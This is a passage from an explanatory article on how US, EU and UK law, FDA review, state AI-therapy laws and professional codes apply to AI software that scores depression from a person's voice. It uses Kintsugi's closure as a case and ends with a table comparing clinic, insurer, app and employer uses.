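Innolitics argues that such costs punish honest companies. Kintsugi could have called its product a wellness tool or added a disclaimer, as many others do, and might have survived. The consultancy sells help with FDA applications, but its point about incentives is fair, because patients gain nothing when the rules push the same model into a less regulated market. But the FDA was asking about matters that Kintsugi's published research had left open, including whether a score would help anyone.

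The company might have failed even with authorisation. According to Innolitics, Pear Therapeutics had three FDA-authorised digital treatments but went bankrupt in 2023, after reporting $12.7 million in revenue against $136 million in expenses. Insurers wanted evidence that such products worked in ordinary care before paying for them.

Chang also told the committee that Kintsugi's customer Dreavita had used the tool in a few hundred visits overseen by an ethics board, which is a more controlled setting than the slides suggested. But Dreavita also used the scores to compare therapists. Its owner could tell new patients how many visits a therapist's patients usually needed before they felt better, and Chang credited this with halving the number of patients who left. Such comparisons could be unfair to a therapist who takes the hardest cases.

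After the closure, Chang told Hart that she worried more about people neglecting the released model than misusing it, because the organisations with the strongest motives to abuse it "face the highest barriers to actually deploying it". That is partly true of Karen's health insurer, which has to worry about regulators and lawyers, but not of her husband or a small employer. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the detailed records of training and testing that regulators expect, which is a barrier for companies that want to use the model properly.

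### What the EU AI Act bans and what it regulates

The EU's AI Act covers voice scoring both as emotion recognition and as a medical device. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their voice or face.

Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned such systems in workplaces and schools unless they serve medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, do not bind courts, but they interpret the medical exception narrowly and give software for detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of what remains illegal. They also treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban would protect Karen during a job interview in Europe.

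The ban would not cover software that scored only the transcript of Karen's interview, because the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, and written words are not biometric data. This leaves a gap, since language models can screen for depression from words alone. The employer would still have to comply with the GDPR and with the Act's separate rules on AI in recruitment.

The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, but doesn't ban it, when it is used on customers on a call line or users of an app. That classification brings duties such as managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. Software that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance is also high-risk, as is software that evaluates workers' performance. The latter could include a European version of Dreavita's comparison of therapists.

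A clinic's screening tool would normally count as high-risk by another route. EU medical device law generally requires an outside body to approve software that informs diagnosis, and the AI Act treats AI devices that need this approval as high-risk.

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties start on August 2, 2026, for emotion recognition, insurance and employment, and on August 2, 2027, for medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than December 2, 2027, and the second to no later than August 2, 2028. The original dates stand unless an amendment replaces them, so a developer should check the Act's current consolidated text.

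Under the Act, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it, starting August 2, 2026. The postponement proposal did not change this simpler duty. If the score from a tool "invisible to the patient" counts as emotion recognition, a European call line using that tool would have to tell callers about it.

### State laws on AI in therapy

Several US states have acted on AI in mental health (Covington, *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices*, 2025). Illinois passed the most relevant law in August 2025. It lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for support such as preparing notes. If the software records or transcribes a session, the therapist must tell the client its purpose in writing and get consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

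The Illinois law also bars therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". That seems to rule out using AI to score depression in therapy sessions, even if the client wants it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

The law's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. If Karen lived in Illinois, her family doctor could run the software during a visit, but her psychologist could not. This is odd, since the psychologist is probably better placed to judge whether the score is wrong, but it fits a law that legislators wrote mainly to stop AI from replacing therapists. How the law applies to an insurer's care manager is less clear, and could depend on whether the manager is a licensed therapist and whether the call counts as therapy.

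Nevada and Utah also passed laws in 2025. Nevada's law restricts mental health providers from using AI to deliver care directly but lets them use it for administrative tasks. Utah's regulates mental health chatbots and limits what their makers can do with users' information. It would probably not cover a program that silently scores Karen's voice, because that program isn't a chatbot.

The consent rules in Maine and Colorado cover the recording and transcription of therapy. Among these laws, only the Illinois ban clearly addresses the inference itself.

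### UK guidance and professional codes

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, so it also treats a depression score as health data. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, issued guidance in 2025 on mental health software. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose and what it does, so software that helps diagnose depression is likely to count as one.

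Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, health organisations should check a product's safety, data protection and regulatory status before using it. Adding a depression score to a scribe would give it a new medical purpose, so it would need a new check. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, warned in 2022 that emotion analysis technology was immature and might never work. The Equality Act generally stops British employers from asking about applicants' health before making a job offer.

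Professional codes add duties that many of these laws don't impose. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to get permission before recording anyone's voice or image. They also remain responsible for interpreting a test when a computer scores it. They should use tests validated for people like the client, or explain the limits of the results. A psychologist who used Kintsugi's model on a pregnant client would have trouble meeting that validation standard, because the model performed at chance level against the PHQ-8 in pregnant women.

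The American Counseling Association's code also requires permission to record sessions. A therapist who records Karen in secret could lose their licence, but professional codes don't cover the software company, the hiring manager or the app's developer, who hold no such licence.

### The four uses compared

The table assumes that the software scores the sound of Karen's voice, and its last row gives the largest gap in each setting.

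| Rule | Clinic | Health insurer's call line | Consumer app | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Applies, but allows scoring for treatment without asking | Applies, but allows scoring for care management without asking | Usually doesn't apply | Doesn't apply to job interviews |
| FTC | Can act against deception by for-profit clinics | Limited power over insurers | Main federal privacy enforcer | No close precedent among its mental health cases |
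| State data laws | Often exempt patient data | Often exempt data under HIPAA | Washington covers inferred health data; California covers apps sold as mental health services | Illinois covers voiceprints; Washington leaves out employees |
| US disability law | Not aimed at care | Not aimed at care management | Doesn't apply | Bars medical tests before a job offer |
| GDPR | Allows use in care by professionals bound to secrecy | Needs explicit consent or a basis in national law | Normally needs explicit consent | Consent is rarely valid |
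| FDA | Medical device | Medical device | Device if meant to detect depression; a wellness label may avoid review | Covers the seller, but hardly an employer running a free model |
| EU AI Act | High-risk as a medical device | Allowed, but high-risk; callers must know | Allowed, but high-risk; users must know | Banned |
| Illinois AI-therapy law | Bars therapists from using it, but not physicians | Unclear | Unclear for a score without therapy | Doesn't apply |
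| Professional codes | Bind clinicians | Bind licensed staff only | Don't bind the developer | Don't bind the employer |
| **Largest gap** | **No general US duty to tell patients about the score** | **A notice about "quality and training" may be all that callers hear** | **The same model can avoid medical review under a wellness label** | **Applicants may never learn of the score; European rules on emotion recognition miss transcripts** |
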